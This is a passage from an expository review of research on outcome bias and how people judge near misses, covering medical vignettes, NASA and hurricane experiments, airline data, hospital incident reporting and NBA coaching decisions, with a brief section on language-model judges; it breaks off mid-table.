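When people rate a decision higher after a success than after a failure, the success may have raised the rating or the failure may have lowered it. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues had a group that judged the decision without hearing the result, so their results don't separate the two effects. This matters for near misses because, if only bad outcomes distort judgment, a reviewer of a harmless event might judge the decision fairly accurately.

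Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, included the missing group, doctors who were not told the outcome. They asked 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners to judge the care in four cases, ranging from excellent to poor. For each case, they randomly chose whether to tell a doctor that the patient did well, that the patient did badly, or nothing about the outcome. Ratings of the excellent care, for a patient with a headache, did not differ significantly between these groups. The table gives the share of doctors who called the care adequate in the other three cases.

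| Case and quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal case, nearly all of the effect came from the bad outcome, which lowered approval. Approval was barely higher among doctors who heard of a good outcome than among those who heard no outcome, perhaps because most doctors already approved of the care. In the chest-pain case, the good outcome had the larger effect. Few doctors approved of the care when they heard no outcome, so a bad outcome could not lower approval much, but three times as many approved when they heard that the patient had done well.

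This is the pattern to worry about with near misses, because a poor decision has the most room to look better. The evidence for it is still thin. The 95% confidence intervals for the 24% and the 8% overlap slightly, and the reported test compares all three groups at once. The comparison would need to be repeated with more doctors and more cases of poor care before anyone relied on it.

Hindsight also affected doctors' estimates of risk. Those who heard that the chest-pain patient had done well put the chance of a bad outcome at 38%, compared with 49% among those who heard no result and 62% among those who heard that the patient had done badly. Unlike Baron and Hershey, Plaum and colleagues did not specify the odds, so some doctors may have approved of the care because the good result made it seem less risky. Hindsight bias and outcome bias both lead reviewers to excuse risky decisions that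 turned out well.

### Why outcomes have this effect

Baron and Hershey attribute outcome bias mainly to the overuse of a rule, judging decisions by their results. They suggest that people may learn this rule partly by watching others get punished for bad results. Some participants in the fourth experiment defended the rule, although the cases they had read were designed to make it useless. Others treated luck as a lasting personal quality, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

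In the second experiment, Baron and Hershey tested their suggestion that attention, or salience, might explain the bias by asking participants how important they found arguments for and against each decision. If it does, arguments for the decision should seem more important after a success, and arguments against it more important after a failure.

That happened when a physician chose surgery, but not when the patient chose or in cases about whether to test for cancer. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference. The gambling experiment gave some further support. Salience therefore seems to account for at most part of the effect.

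Some participants in Aiyer and colleagues' replication objected to the surgery on ethical grounds, mostly because they thought the patient should have made the decision. Among those who read that the physician decided, 29 of 175 raised ethical concerns when the operation failed, compared with 16 of 177 when it succeeded. The patient had no more say in the successful version, but participants seem to have thought of the objection less often.

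Under regret theory, by contrast, people compare what they got with what the other option would have given them in the same circumstances. Economists developed this model of choice in the early 1980s. Suppose the man in the roulette example takes the certain $200 and then learns what the wheel would have done. He has missed an extra $100 if it would have paid out, but is $200 better off than if he had gambled if it would not. Either way, he has the same $200 and made the same choice at the same odds.

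Participants nevertheless rated his choice at 9.3 when the gamble would have won and 15.1 when it would have lost. The gap averaged 5.0 points over four such pairs, so participants were judging the decision partly by a result he never received.

The same comparison could make precautions look wasteful after a near miss. A reviewer who knows that nothing went wrong may think that an agent wasted time by stopping for a safety check, since skipping it would have been faster and done no harm. Baron and Hershey did not test safety checks, so this extrapolates from their result.

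Outcomes may also change what people regard as normal. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether most people would have chosen the operation. Participants agreed more after a success (4.04 out of 5) than after a failure (3.78). In an exploratory analysis that was not preregistered, this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome effect, a result the researchers treat as an early indication. If it holds up, a shortcut that happened to do no harm could later seem like what any sensible person would have done.

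### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other AI systems, but no published experiment appears to test these judges directly for outcome bias. The nearest work concerns hindsight bias, which a model could show without letting outcomes change how it rates decisions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Malberg and colleagues that tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight. It also cites Matsuura and colleagues, who found that knowing the outcome shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

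A known weakness of model judges looks more like outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in a chain of reasoning and considers only whether the final answer is correct. A faulty argument that reaches the right answer is somewhat like a lucky escape. But a model may approve of the argument because it never noticed the error, and it might have missed it even if the answer had been wrong. To distinguish outcome bias from a failure to notice errors, an experimenter could adapt Baron and Hershey's method by giving the model the same record of an agent's actions, with the same stated odds, and changing only the reported outcome.

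## Experiments on how people read near misses

The Dutch supervisors who passed a trainee because the patient happened to recover were judging something that had already happened, but people also use lucky escapes to decide what to do next. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University began studying these decisions in the 2000s, and Matthew Cronin of George Mason University joined them for some of the work. In their experiments, people who learned of a lucky escape usually took fewer precautions than people who learned of none, unless the account drew attention to the damage that had nearly happened.

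### Rating a manager whose mission was lucky

In their first study, published in 2008, Dillon and Tinsley asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups gave similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure.

By Baron and Hershey's standard, a reader who knows everything the manager knew should rate the same decisions equally, whatever the outcome. An unbiased reader would therefore give the success and the near miss similar ratings. The bias is the gap between those ratings and the rating for the failure.

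Readers who don't know everything can learn from a near miss that a problem got far enough to threaten the mission, which they might never learn from a clean success. That gives them a reason to examine the manager's decisions more closely, and perhaps to rate the manager lower, but the participants' ratings hardly reflected this. Dillon and Tinsley argue that when nobody holds a manager accountable for a near miss, both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn.

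### Felt risk and calculated risk

In Dillon and Tinsley's next experiments, participants made decisions themselves instead of rating someone else's. They ran a simulated rover mission, entering orders for each day's operations and consulting estimates of wheel damage. The student participants also read how their payoffs would work, so their choice was not purely hypothetical. The groups received the same data on failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses. People in that group chose the riskier option more often.

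A riskier choice can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day's driving earns 10 points and a broken wheel loses 100. Driving is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a break is below 10%, so a participant who puts the chance at 20% should stop the rover. If the participant learns of an earlier escape and lowers that estimate to 5%, driving becomes the better choice. A participant who still puts the chance at 20% has no more reason to drive than before.

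Dillon and Tinsley distinguished calculated risk, the statistical probability a person would assign to failure, from felt risk, how dangerous the situation seems. Their analysis suggested that near-miss information lowered felt risk without necessarily lowering calculated risk, so they doubted that Bayesian updating explained the riskier choices.

They speculated that people work out statistical risk by applying rules, while felt risk comes from association, as a new situation calls up memories of similar ones. An engineer in the password case could write in a risk assessment that an expired password blocks a deletion on one day in 90, and still feel that the database is well protected because the last deletion attempt failed.

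The weak point in this account is that participants read the probability on a screen and may simply repeat it when a researcher asks, even if they privately think it too high for this rover. Their choices would then follow a lower estimate that they never reported. A bet could help reveal this estimate. The experimenter might let participants choose between winning a prize if the wheel breaks and winning the same prize in a draw with known odds, and see how their choice changes as the odds change. Without such a test, the 2008 results make rational updating a less likely explanation but don't exclude it.

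### Floods and hurricanes

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) examined household decisions in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In one study, participants with information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to a release on the press service Newswise, they chose less cover than other participants, and in some cases none. The effect appeared both in the general public and in people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters, whom the release calls experts.

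The other study concerned evacuation before a hurricane. This time Dillon and colleagues also varied the stated probability of hurricane damage, and near-miss information still had a strong effect. People who don't know the odds might reasonably use a past escape to estimate them. Participants who were told the odds had less need to do this, which makes it harder to explain their reassurance as a reasonable estimate of the risk.

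They could still have had some reason to buy less insurance, because the odds for a district aren't the odds for one house. For example, suppose a certain kind of storm floods 30% of the homes in a town. Half the homes stand on low ground and flood 50% of the time, and half stand on slightly higher ground and flood 10% of the time. An owner who doesn't know which kind of home they have should start at 30%. After one storm without a flood, the chance that the house is on the higher ground goes up from 50% to 64%, and the estimated risk from the next storm falls to 24%. After three storms without a flood, the estimated risk falls to 16%, so the owner can rationally buy less insurance.

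As with the expired password, the owner also has to ask whether whatever prevented the damage will be there next time. The researchers' own examples of luck differ on this point. In one, listed by Newswise, a storm turns and narrowly misses a large city, which is no evidence of how well the city would have coped. In another, trees happened to shield a house from a mudslide, and those trees may still be standing. An experiment gives the clearest evidence of bias when the escape it describes depended on luck that can't be relied on again, as the storm's turn did.

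Dillon's explanation in the release is that people may accept that chance saved them and still come to see the good outcome as "more of a sure thing". If that is right, telling them they were lucky might not be enough, since they may already agree.

Dillon traces the work on hurricanes to Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's 1998 study of real evacuations. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran threatened later that year. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect among people in South Carolina and found none. When people decided what to do about Fran, having left too early for Bertha played only a minor part.

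This conflicts less with the insurance and evacuation experiments than it may seem to. People who evacuate for a storm that misses them have taken a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary, and they may remember the trouble and expense, whereas people who stay and escape damage have skipped a precaution without being harmed. Both experiences could make the next evacuation look less worthwhile, but for different reasons, and a single count of "near misses" would mix them.

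### How a detail of possible damage changes the response

In their 2012 experiments, Tinsley and colleagues tested whether a near miss could also make people more careful. The three settings were a household deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. Participants varied in their real expertise with hazards. In all three settings, people who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and made riskier choices. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did not show this effect and were more willing to protect themselves.

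A small change in wording can be enough for this. An invented notice to a homeowner might read, "Three storms like this one have passed since you moved in. Your house was undamaged." A second version might add, "In the last one, a tree fell across the drive where you usually park." The house has survived three storms in both versions, but the added sentence gives the owner a specific example of what the next storm could do.

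Dillon explains the reversal by saying that a description of possible harm "adds information that counteracts" the reassurance. If so, the homeowner who reads the longer notice has learned something about the hazard, and becoming more careful may be reasonable. The experiments therefore don't fully isolate the effect of interpretation. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts, including the fallen tree, and change only the name for the event or the order of the facts.

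The difference may not matter much to someone writing up an incident, because a bare entry such as "deletion failed, no data lost" gives a manager both less evidence of danger and less reason to imagine it.

People who hear of a vulnerable near miss are more likely to protect themselves than people who hear of a resilient one, but this may be only because resilient near misses make people less cautious. Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, reads the research as showing that people who hear of a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear of no near miss at all. If he is right, a well-written near-miss report protects readers from false reassurance but does little more, and safety staff who circulate such reports to make colleagues more careful than before may be disappointed.

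Sandman makes an exception for very frightening cases. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania badly damaged the plant but released little radiation. The public saw nuclear power going wrong, while the industry saw proof that its plants were safe. Experiments in which people read a few paragraphs about a storm probably can't produce that kind of alarm, so they may understate the effect of a vivid near miss.

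### Which part of the risk judgment moves

Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and a near miss could change a person's view of either. Dillon believes that a near miss, through its influence on memory, changes people's sense of the danger or the consequences but leaves their estimate of the likelihood much the same. This is close to the 2008 idea of felt risk. It fits less well with Dillon's remark about outcomes that seem "more of a sure thing", which sounds like a change in estimated likelihood.

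The two possibilities call for different remedies. If people underestimate the chance of another disaster, telling them the odds should correct them. If they know the odds but no longer picture the harm, describing the harm should work better. Two findings favour the second possibility. Near-miss information still influenced people when Dillon and colleagues varied the stated probability of damage, and details of harm reversed its effect. Neither finding is decisive, because reading about a fallen tree can also make people think another is more likely to fall.

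The first experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* tested whether near misses make people bolder or more hopeful. Participants faced a hurricane threat in one of three conditions: with no information about an earlier near miss, after reading about one with no negative consequences, or after reading about one with prominent negative details. Those who read about the near miss with no negative consequences were less likely to take protective measures than either of the other groups.

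The researchers also measured each person's general level of optimism and their risk propensity, meaning their general willingness to take risks. Risk propensity stayed stable across the three conditions, but people who read of an escape without obvious signs of damage were more optimistic. Optimism statistically mediated the effect, meaning the data fitted a chain in which the near-miss account raised optimism and higher optimism reduced protective action. Participants apparently expected things to go well, rather than having become more willing to take risks.

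It is difficult to establish that the accounts affect protective action by changing optimism. The experimenters chose who read which account but only measured optimism, so its link with protective action is a correlation. Participants who had already decided to stay at home might report more optimism to feel comfortable with that choice. A stronger test would raise or lower optimism by some means unrelated to storms and then check whether evacuation decisions also changed.

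The optimism was general, so if the result holds, a family reassured by a storm that missed them might also become less careful about other hazards, such as fire. This wider effect is a guess, because the experiment concerned only hurricanes. A second study in the same paper tested risk messages that might offset the reassurance.

### Whether the reading belongs to the person

Some people may be inclined to find near misses reassuring whatever the details. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* (2017) describes the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure this inclination as a psychological trait. The 298 people in its trial came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

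The developers chose the best of their 21 draft items using item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate each answer to an underlying trait, here the tendency to see near misses as vulnerable or resilient. A good item draws different answers from people who differ on the trait. The items were polytomous, meaning that each had more than two possible answers, such as degrees of agreement. The developers also checked whether the items measured a common trait and how reliably they did so.

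The developers checked whether their new scale measured something that existing questionnaires already cover. They compared it with questionnaires on risk taking and on locus of control, which is how far people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them, and report that it is distinct from both.

That distinctness, and the scale's success in predicting reactions to a near-disaster, support the view that how people read a near miss depends on the person as well as the event, but they don't show how stable the tendency is. In the hurricane experiment, general optimism, which people often consider a lasting trait, shifted after participants read a short account. Near-miss appraisal might shift too after a real accident. Testing the same people months apart, and on hazards as different as floods and software faults, would help settle whether the tendency is a trait or a mood.

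### How far the findings can be trusted

Most of these results come from people reading about imaginary events, so nobody in the insurance study could lose a house. Students in the rover exercise could lose part of a payment, which partly addresses this limitation, but that is still very different from losing a home or a spacecraft. Many participants were also lay people making one choice about an unfamiliar hazard, whereas someone who prepares for hurricanes every year has neighbours to copy and past decisions to remember. Dillon acknowledges that neighbours' actions affect people's precautions, and names group decisions as a subject for further research.

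The findings are harder to dismiss as beginners' mistakes because the participants included NASA staff and risk specialists. Those participants' responses also bear on the earlier question of whether people know the ratio of near misses to accidents. Sandman suggests that safety professionals roughly know this ratio and so rationally take each near miss as a warning, while workers who don't know it can just as rationally find the same event reassuring.

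Sandman offers this as a hypothesis and knows of no study that tests it. The insurance result counts against it somewhat, because people with a specific interest in risk and disasters also found the near miss reassuring. But an interest in disasters doesn't mean someone knows the ratio of near misses to floods for a particular house. A fairer test would teach half the participants that ratio and leave the other half to guess. If Sandman is right, the same near miss should make the informed half more careful and the other half less careful.

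The programme also relies heavily on one small group. Looking back on the research in 2023, Tinsley blamed organisations' failure to learn from near misses partly on bad leadership and partly on "more basic psychological factors", and thanked Dillon among those who had made the work possible. The strength of the case therefore depends partly on other researchers' results, which are mixed.

In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) varied whether participants had previously experienced a near miss and whether their choices were presented as possible gains or possible losses. When the choices were presented as gains, a near miss significantly increased the choice of safer responses, whereas the flood and rover studies would suggest that it leads people to take more risk.

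These participants may have seen their near miss as vulnerable, which would reconcile the results. But if researchers infer that reading from the choice itself, the theory could explain any result, because a near miss would count as vulnerable whenever caution rose and resilient whenever it fell. Researchers therefore have to establish the reading separately from the choice. They can control the details that participants see, as Tinsley and colleagues did, or measure how people interpret the event before asking what they would do.

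Aviation research also supports the Georgetown findings. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes an experiment in which 142 pilots read stories about pilots who flew into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly by instruments alone. Each story began the same way and ended with an uneventful landing, a crash, or a close call in which the pilot flew into poor visibility and managed to turn back. Participants rated the quality of the pilot's decisions and the amount of risk taken. As the headline indicates, the researchers are concerned that pilots may draw the wrong lesson from a close call. The experiment complements the hurricane studies because its participants were judging a hazard from their own field.

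Research on farm safety has produced mixed results. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on agricultural students in Ireland, cites several studies in which farmers became more averse to risk after a near miss, and others in which they came to see severe injury as less likely and felt more in control. It cites three of the same sources for both findings, so results may differ within studies as well as between them. Some evidence also suggests that the extra caution fades with time, which an experiment can't detect if it asks for a decision minutes after a near miss.

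The evidence is fairly good that a bland account of a lucky escape can make people take more risk. It is weaker on how often this happens outside the experiments, and on whether people who take more risk are making a mistake. The 2011 evacuation study comes closest to showing a mistake, because its participants were given the odds, but some might have thought the odds didn't apply to them.

### The untested comparison with a working safeguard

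Chance played a part, usually the main part, in all the near misses that Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin studied. They conclude that people "appear to mistake such good fortune as an indicator of resiliency". Their results are consistent with that, but they didn't compare lucky escapes with escapes due to a safeguard that worked. Participants would have to be just as reassured by a storm that turned away as by a flood wall that held to show that they couldn't tell luck from protection, and they might be far more reassured by the wall.

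The pilot experiment comes a little nearer, since the pilot in the close call escaped by turning back, not simply by chance. But the same pilot had flown into the danger, and nobody had planned the turn in advance as a barrier. If a participant approved of the pilot, it would be hard to tell whether they were rewarding the recovery or excusing the take-off. In a similar example from Sandman, a driver who is texting drifts out of lane, looks up in time and steers back, and may well conclude, "I'm a really good driver!" The driver did steer back skilfully, but looking up in time was probably luck.

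A direct test could use the password case. Four groups would each read a different log, in which either an approval step or an expired password blocks the agent's deletion, with or without a description of the customer records at stake. A fifth group would read about the agent and its controls but not about any incident. Everyone would then estimate how many of the next 100 dangerous commands would do harm, and decide whether to leave the agent's access unchanged.

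A careful reader's estimate should fall when the approval step prevents the harm and rise when only luck does, as in the earlier example of a monitor of unknown quality. If both groups felt equally reassured, they would be treating luck as if it were a safeguard.

Participants would have to work out the cause from the log themselves, as an engineer does with a real one. A log that described the escape as lucky would test whether people believe what they read. It would also help to ask half of the participants to write down what blocked the command before they made their estimates. If only that half answered well, the result would show that people can recognise luck but seldom look for it.

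## Field data from airlines, a hospital, a hurricane and basketball

Researchers have also studied airlines, hospital staff, households in the path of a hurricane and basketball coaches. These people and organisations had more at stake than people reading an invented log or a short story about a storm, but the researchers had much less control over what their subjects knew and why they acted.

### Airlines and near misses that looked harmless

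Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used data on US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines became safer after accidents and near misses. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those at other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

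The researchers used Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts of events such as accidents per year, with fixed effects for each airline. The fixed effects allow for lasting differences between airlines, so the analysis mainly compares each airline with itself at other times. Without them, a cautious airline that recorded many near misses and had few accidents could make it look as if recording near misses prevents accidents.

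Madsen and colleagues classed a near miss as "benign" if events of its type had not yet led to an accident. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* lists several such types, including the incapacitation of a crew member, faulty cockpit displays, taxiway congestion and false alarms. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss if it fitted a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. A release on Newswise gives fires on board and ice on the wings as examples.

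"Benign" therefore refers to the history of a type of event. The label is only an indirect sign that people saw a particular near miss as resilient, and it doesn't show what prevented the harm. If one pilot collapses and the other lands the aircraft, a safeguard has worked, because a second pilot is there partly for that purpose. If an aircraft rolls forward on a runway when it should have stopped, and nothing happens to be in the way, luck prevented the harm. An airline could reasonably change nothing after the first event, but if it changed nothing after the second, it would be ignoring a warning.

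The airlines' behaviour may also have been more sensible than it looks. A type of event that happens often and has never caused an accident may be less dangerous than a fire, and airlines have limited time for investigations. Fixing such a problem would do little to reduce accidents, so an airline could learn a good deal from benign near misses without much visible improvement in its accident record. Evidence of what airlines changed, such as procedures or training, would help to settle this.

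But a clean history does little to protect against a rare combination of errors. In a press release that The Daily Universe quotes, Madsen cites studies showing that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, and says that very few of these errors lead to an accident. Because so many errors are harmless, it is hard to know which ones to worry about.

Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance data from four airports, in which aircraft on taxiways came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and 6 times at Minneapolis. No aircraft collided at any of the four airports. Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta is more likely to have a collision in future or is better at handling aircraft close together.

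The ranking of the airports depends on the measure. Georgetown University describes these close calls as 31% more frequent at Atlanta, but by its figures the rate was about 8.3 per 100,000 aircraft interactions there and 9.3 at Minneapolis. Memphis had only 5 close calls but the highest rate of the four airports, about 30 per 100,000. None of these counts show whether a controller, a pilot or luck prevented the collision.

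### Which near misses hospital staff report

Organisations can learn only from the near misses they hear about. Researchers studied the reporting of near misses in the radiation oncology department of an academic hospital, focusing on psychological safety, the belief that it is safe to take risks with colleagues, such as admitting a mistake or raising a problem.

For *Psychological safety and near miss events in radiation oncology*, Kundu, Jung and colleagues surveyed a radiation oncology department, and 95 of its 127 staff responded. The researchers described six versions of an event involving a patient with a pacemaker, who needs clearance from a heart specialist before radiation. Staff rated each version from 1 (failure) to 7 (success), and judged how likely other people would be to report it, from 1 (least likely) to 7 (most likely).

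| What happened | Success rating | Likelihood that others would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff checked, and the patient had no pacemaker | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| A systematic pacemaker check averted harm | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| An incidental pacemaker check averted harm | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| The patient happened not to have a pacemaker | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| The patient had a pacemaker but suffered no harm | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| The patient had a pacemaker and developed an irregular heartbeat | 1.2 | 6.5 |

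Staff rated the systematic check about as highly as routine care, and rated the lucky escapes as failures. These ratings come closer than the hurricane experiments to comparing luck with a working safeguard, and they are evidence against the idea that people generally confuse the two.

The task was easier than reviewing a real incident because the descriptions told staff what had averted the harm, and each person saw all six versions, which made the differences obvious. Staff rated how successful the event was, so their answers don't show whether a lucky escape would have made them feel safer about the next patient.

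A fuller analysis covered 78 staff and five scenarios: standard care, an event that caused harm, and three near misses at different distances from harm. In the most distant near miss, harm "could have happened". The other two were a "fortuitous catch" and an event in which harm "almost happened". Greater psychological safety was associated with 1.60 times the odds of being more willing to report for each of these two near misses, and 1.96 times the odds when harm occurred. The association was not statistically significant for standard care or the most distant near miss.

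Among near misses, psychological safety therefore seemed to matter most when harm came close, perhaps because a close call is more likely to expose someone's mistake. Only 15% of the 95 staff in the earlier analysis said they would mind if someone submitted an incident about them, but 45% assumed others would. Some may have kept quiet to protect colleagues who wouldn't have objected.

The evidence for a steady increase as harm gets closer is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the event that almost caused harm runs from 1.07 to 2.37, so the true effect could be small or large. Finding a significant effect in one scenario but not in another also doesn't show that the two effects differ.

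Staff were also more willing to report a near miss they considered a failure than one they considered a success. Kundu, Jung and Valle (2021), in *Missing the near miss*, likewise concluded that how staff perceive a near miss can influence their willingness to report it.

Reviewers may therefore never see the near misses that most need a second opinion. An engineer who reads the expired password case as "access controls held" has little reason to report it. Reviewers then receive mostly near misses that someone has already recognised as warnings, and may conclude that staff are good at recognising near misses.

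Reports can also make a good safeguard look worse than it is. Suppose a check stops 90 out of 100 errors and luck prevents harm from the other 10. If staff report 20% of the successful checks and 80% of the lucky escapes, the reviewer receives 18 reports of successful checks and 8 of lucky escapes, and the check would appear to stop 69% of errors instead of 90%.

Fear can make a department look safer than a more open one if people compare only the number of close calls reported. If two departments each had 100 close calls, staff in the more fearful one might report 50. Staff in the other would report about 62 if greater psychological safety multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.60. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a systematic review, warns that a low reporting rate may reflect good teamwork, but may also reflect underreporting or fear.

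These results concern what people said they would report, and actual reports can show a different pattern. *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems* (Jung, Kundu and Raldow, 2023) compared survey answers with reports from 2018 in a radiation oncology department. Senior doctors had the highest average psychological safety, at 5.68 out of 7, and radiation therapists had the lowest, at 3.56. But doctors filed the fewest reports. The therapists filed 1.35 identifiable reports per person, and the physicists and dosimetrists, who also scored low on safety, filed 1.78.

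Both findings can be true. Therapists may file more reports than doctors because they see more errors, while the therapists who feel safest still report more than other therapists. Interviews also suggested that people who were afraid to speak up in person found the computer system safer. One senior doctor preferred to talk to the manager "one-on-one" about a big issue. That may fix the problem quickly, but a later reviewer who relies on the reporting system won't know the problem happened.

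The comparison also excludes the 74 anonymous reports among that year's 203, and any events that nobody reported. In a 2011 survey of four academic radiation oncology practices, described by OncLive, 97% of staff felt responsible for reporting near misses and errors. Up to 33% had been involved in or known about a minor event that they didn't report.

### Worry before and after Hurricane Dorian

Surveys can record near misses that people would never report, if researchers ask at the right time. In 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian, which reached the highest hurricane category, to strike Florida, but it never made landfall there. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas by telephone over five days as the storm approached, and surveyed 255 of the same households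 again several months later.

Average worry about flooding at home fell from 2.6 to 2.4, a small but statistically significant change. Three other measures also fell, but not significantly: people's concern about the consequences of a flood, their estimate of the yearly chance of one at their home, and their estimate of the repair costs.

Lower worry isn't an error in itself, because people have more reason to feel anxious when a powerful hurricane is approaching than when it has gone. De Wolf and colleagues had no survey from before the threat, so worry may have returned to its usual level.

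An unjustified change in residents' estimates of the chance of a flood would be a clearer sign of error. Dorian's turn away from Florida is almost no evidence of how well a particular house would withstand a flood or where the next hurricane will go. A well-informed resident should therefore have kept roughly the same estimate, and on average the residents did.

A lower estimate would have been more accurate for some residents. Judged against official flood maps, 26% of residents in the first survey overestimated their yearly chance of a flood and 14% underestimated it. More than half overestimated the likely damage.

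The results fit Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between felt risk and calculated risk, because worry fell while the estimated probability stayed about the same. They fit less well with the hurricane experiment in which a near miss raised optimism but did not change people's willingness to take risks. In Florida, average risk aversion fell from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale. De Wolf and colleagues suggest that the emergency had made people unusually cautious, so this drop too may have been a return to normal.

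The evidence has other weaknesses. Only 12% of the people contacted for the first survey responded, and they were older, richer and better educated than the coastal population as a whole. The fall in worry had a p-value of 0.017, meaning a change at least this large would occur 1.7% of the time if average worry had not really changed. That passes the usual 5% threshold but not the 1.25% threshold set by a strict correction for testing four measures. The follow-up compared feelings and beliefs, so it can't show whether people who worried less took fewer precautions.

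### Close games in professional basketball

In the airline and hurricane studies, people might have had good reasons to respond as they did. In sport, researchers can find cases where the result carries almost no useful information. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, examined how coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the main American professional league, changed their teams after winning or losing.

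A basketball coach can learn something about the team from a heavy defeat, but almost nothing from a one-point defeat that a one-point win would not also show, because one lucky shot can decide a game that close. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly identical records in the five games before and the five games after.

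A coach who learned only from the team's performance should respond almost identically to a close win and a close loss. But across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, so they were responding to the result itself. *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a release from the researchers' university, BYU, gives a larger difference, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses.

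Lefgren and colleagues' 2011 working paper on American football, which has the same main title, models the reasoning mathematically. A coach starts with some belief about which of two plans is better and updates it after each game using the winning or losing margin. An outcome-biased coach counts the win or loss as extra evidence, even though the margin already contains that information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right plan wins by 3 points on average and the wrong one loses by 3, each with a standard deviation of 12 points. The coach starts out 55% sure that the current plan is right and will switch if that falls below 50%. A margin of *P* points then multiplies the odds that the plan is right by *e* to the power of *P*/24. The biased coach also multiplies the odds by 1.5 after a win and divides them by 1.5 after a loss.

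| Result | Unbiased coach's confidence in the plan | Biased coach's confidence in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Win by 1 point | 56% | 66% |
| Loss by 1 point | 54% | 44% |

The unbiased coach keeps the plan after either result and would switch only after losing by 5 points or more. The biased coach switches after losing by a single point. Other unbiased coaches would switch at different margins because they have different starting beliefs. If coaches were unbiased, the share who made changes should therefore rise gradually over thousands of games as results got worse. The researchers instead found a sudden jump between a one-point win and a one-point loss.

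Free throws provide another test, because a coach has little control over how accurately opponents shoot them. If an opponent made 80% of its free throws instead of 70%, the coach became about half a percentage point more likely to change the starting line-up. This effect is small, but an opponent's good luck gives the coach no reason to change the line-up. Betting markets didn't seem able to predict this luck, since opponents' free-throw accuracy had almost no correlation with the points difference bookmakers expected.

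Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same pattern in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and American professional football, though in some cases the effect had weakened over time. The 2011 working paper, which covers 5,661 football games, also found that coaches changed their attacking strategy when the defence was responsible for a failure.

A narrow win resembles a near miss, since a slightly different bounce would have turned it into a defeat. The winning coach has almost as much reason to reconsider the line-up as the losing coach, but is less likely to change it. This difference alone doesn't show whether winners change too little or losers change too much. BYU reports that, in the researchers' model, hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, which suggests that at least some coaches overreact to losing.

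Coaches may also change the line-up for reasons other than their beliefs about it. Teams often fire coaches for losing, so a coach who knows that a one-point loss means very little may still want to be seen responding to it. This is sensible when employers judge by results, and the data can't easily distinguish it from the coach's own outcome bias. The same difficulty would arise with a safety manager who orders changes only after an accident.

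### Comparing the field with the laboratory

The basketball results are consistent with Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment, in which people rated a gamble more highly when it won, even though the result was no evidence of how good the choice was. They also extend the finding to experts making decisions about their own work, whereas most laboratory studies of outcome bias ask people to judge someone else.

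The airline results agree with Tinsley and colleagues' experiments, in which signs of possible damage made people more cautious after a near miss. But the researchers chose who saw those signs, whereas airlines encountered obvious and less obvious dangers during normal operations, and the two kinds of event may have differed in how dangerous they were.

The hospital survey fits the theory poorly, because staff treated lucky escapes as failures. Perhaps people recognise luck when someone describes it plainly but overlook it when they have to work out the cause themselves. That would reconcile the results, but none of these studies tested it.

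Each of the four studies lacks information that another one has.

| Study | Could the researchers identify luck? | Did they ask how people read the event? | Did they observe what people did next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines (Madsen and colleagues) | No, they grouped events by type | No | Indirectly, through safety performance |
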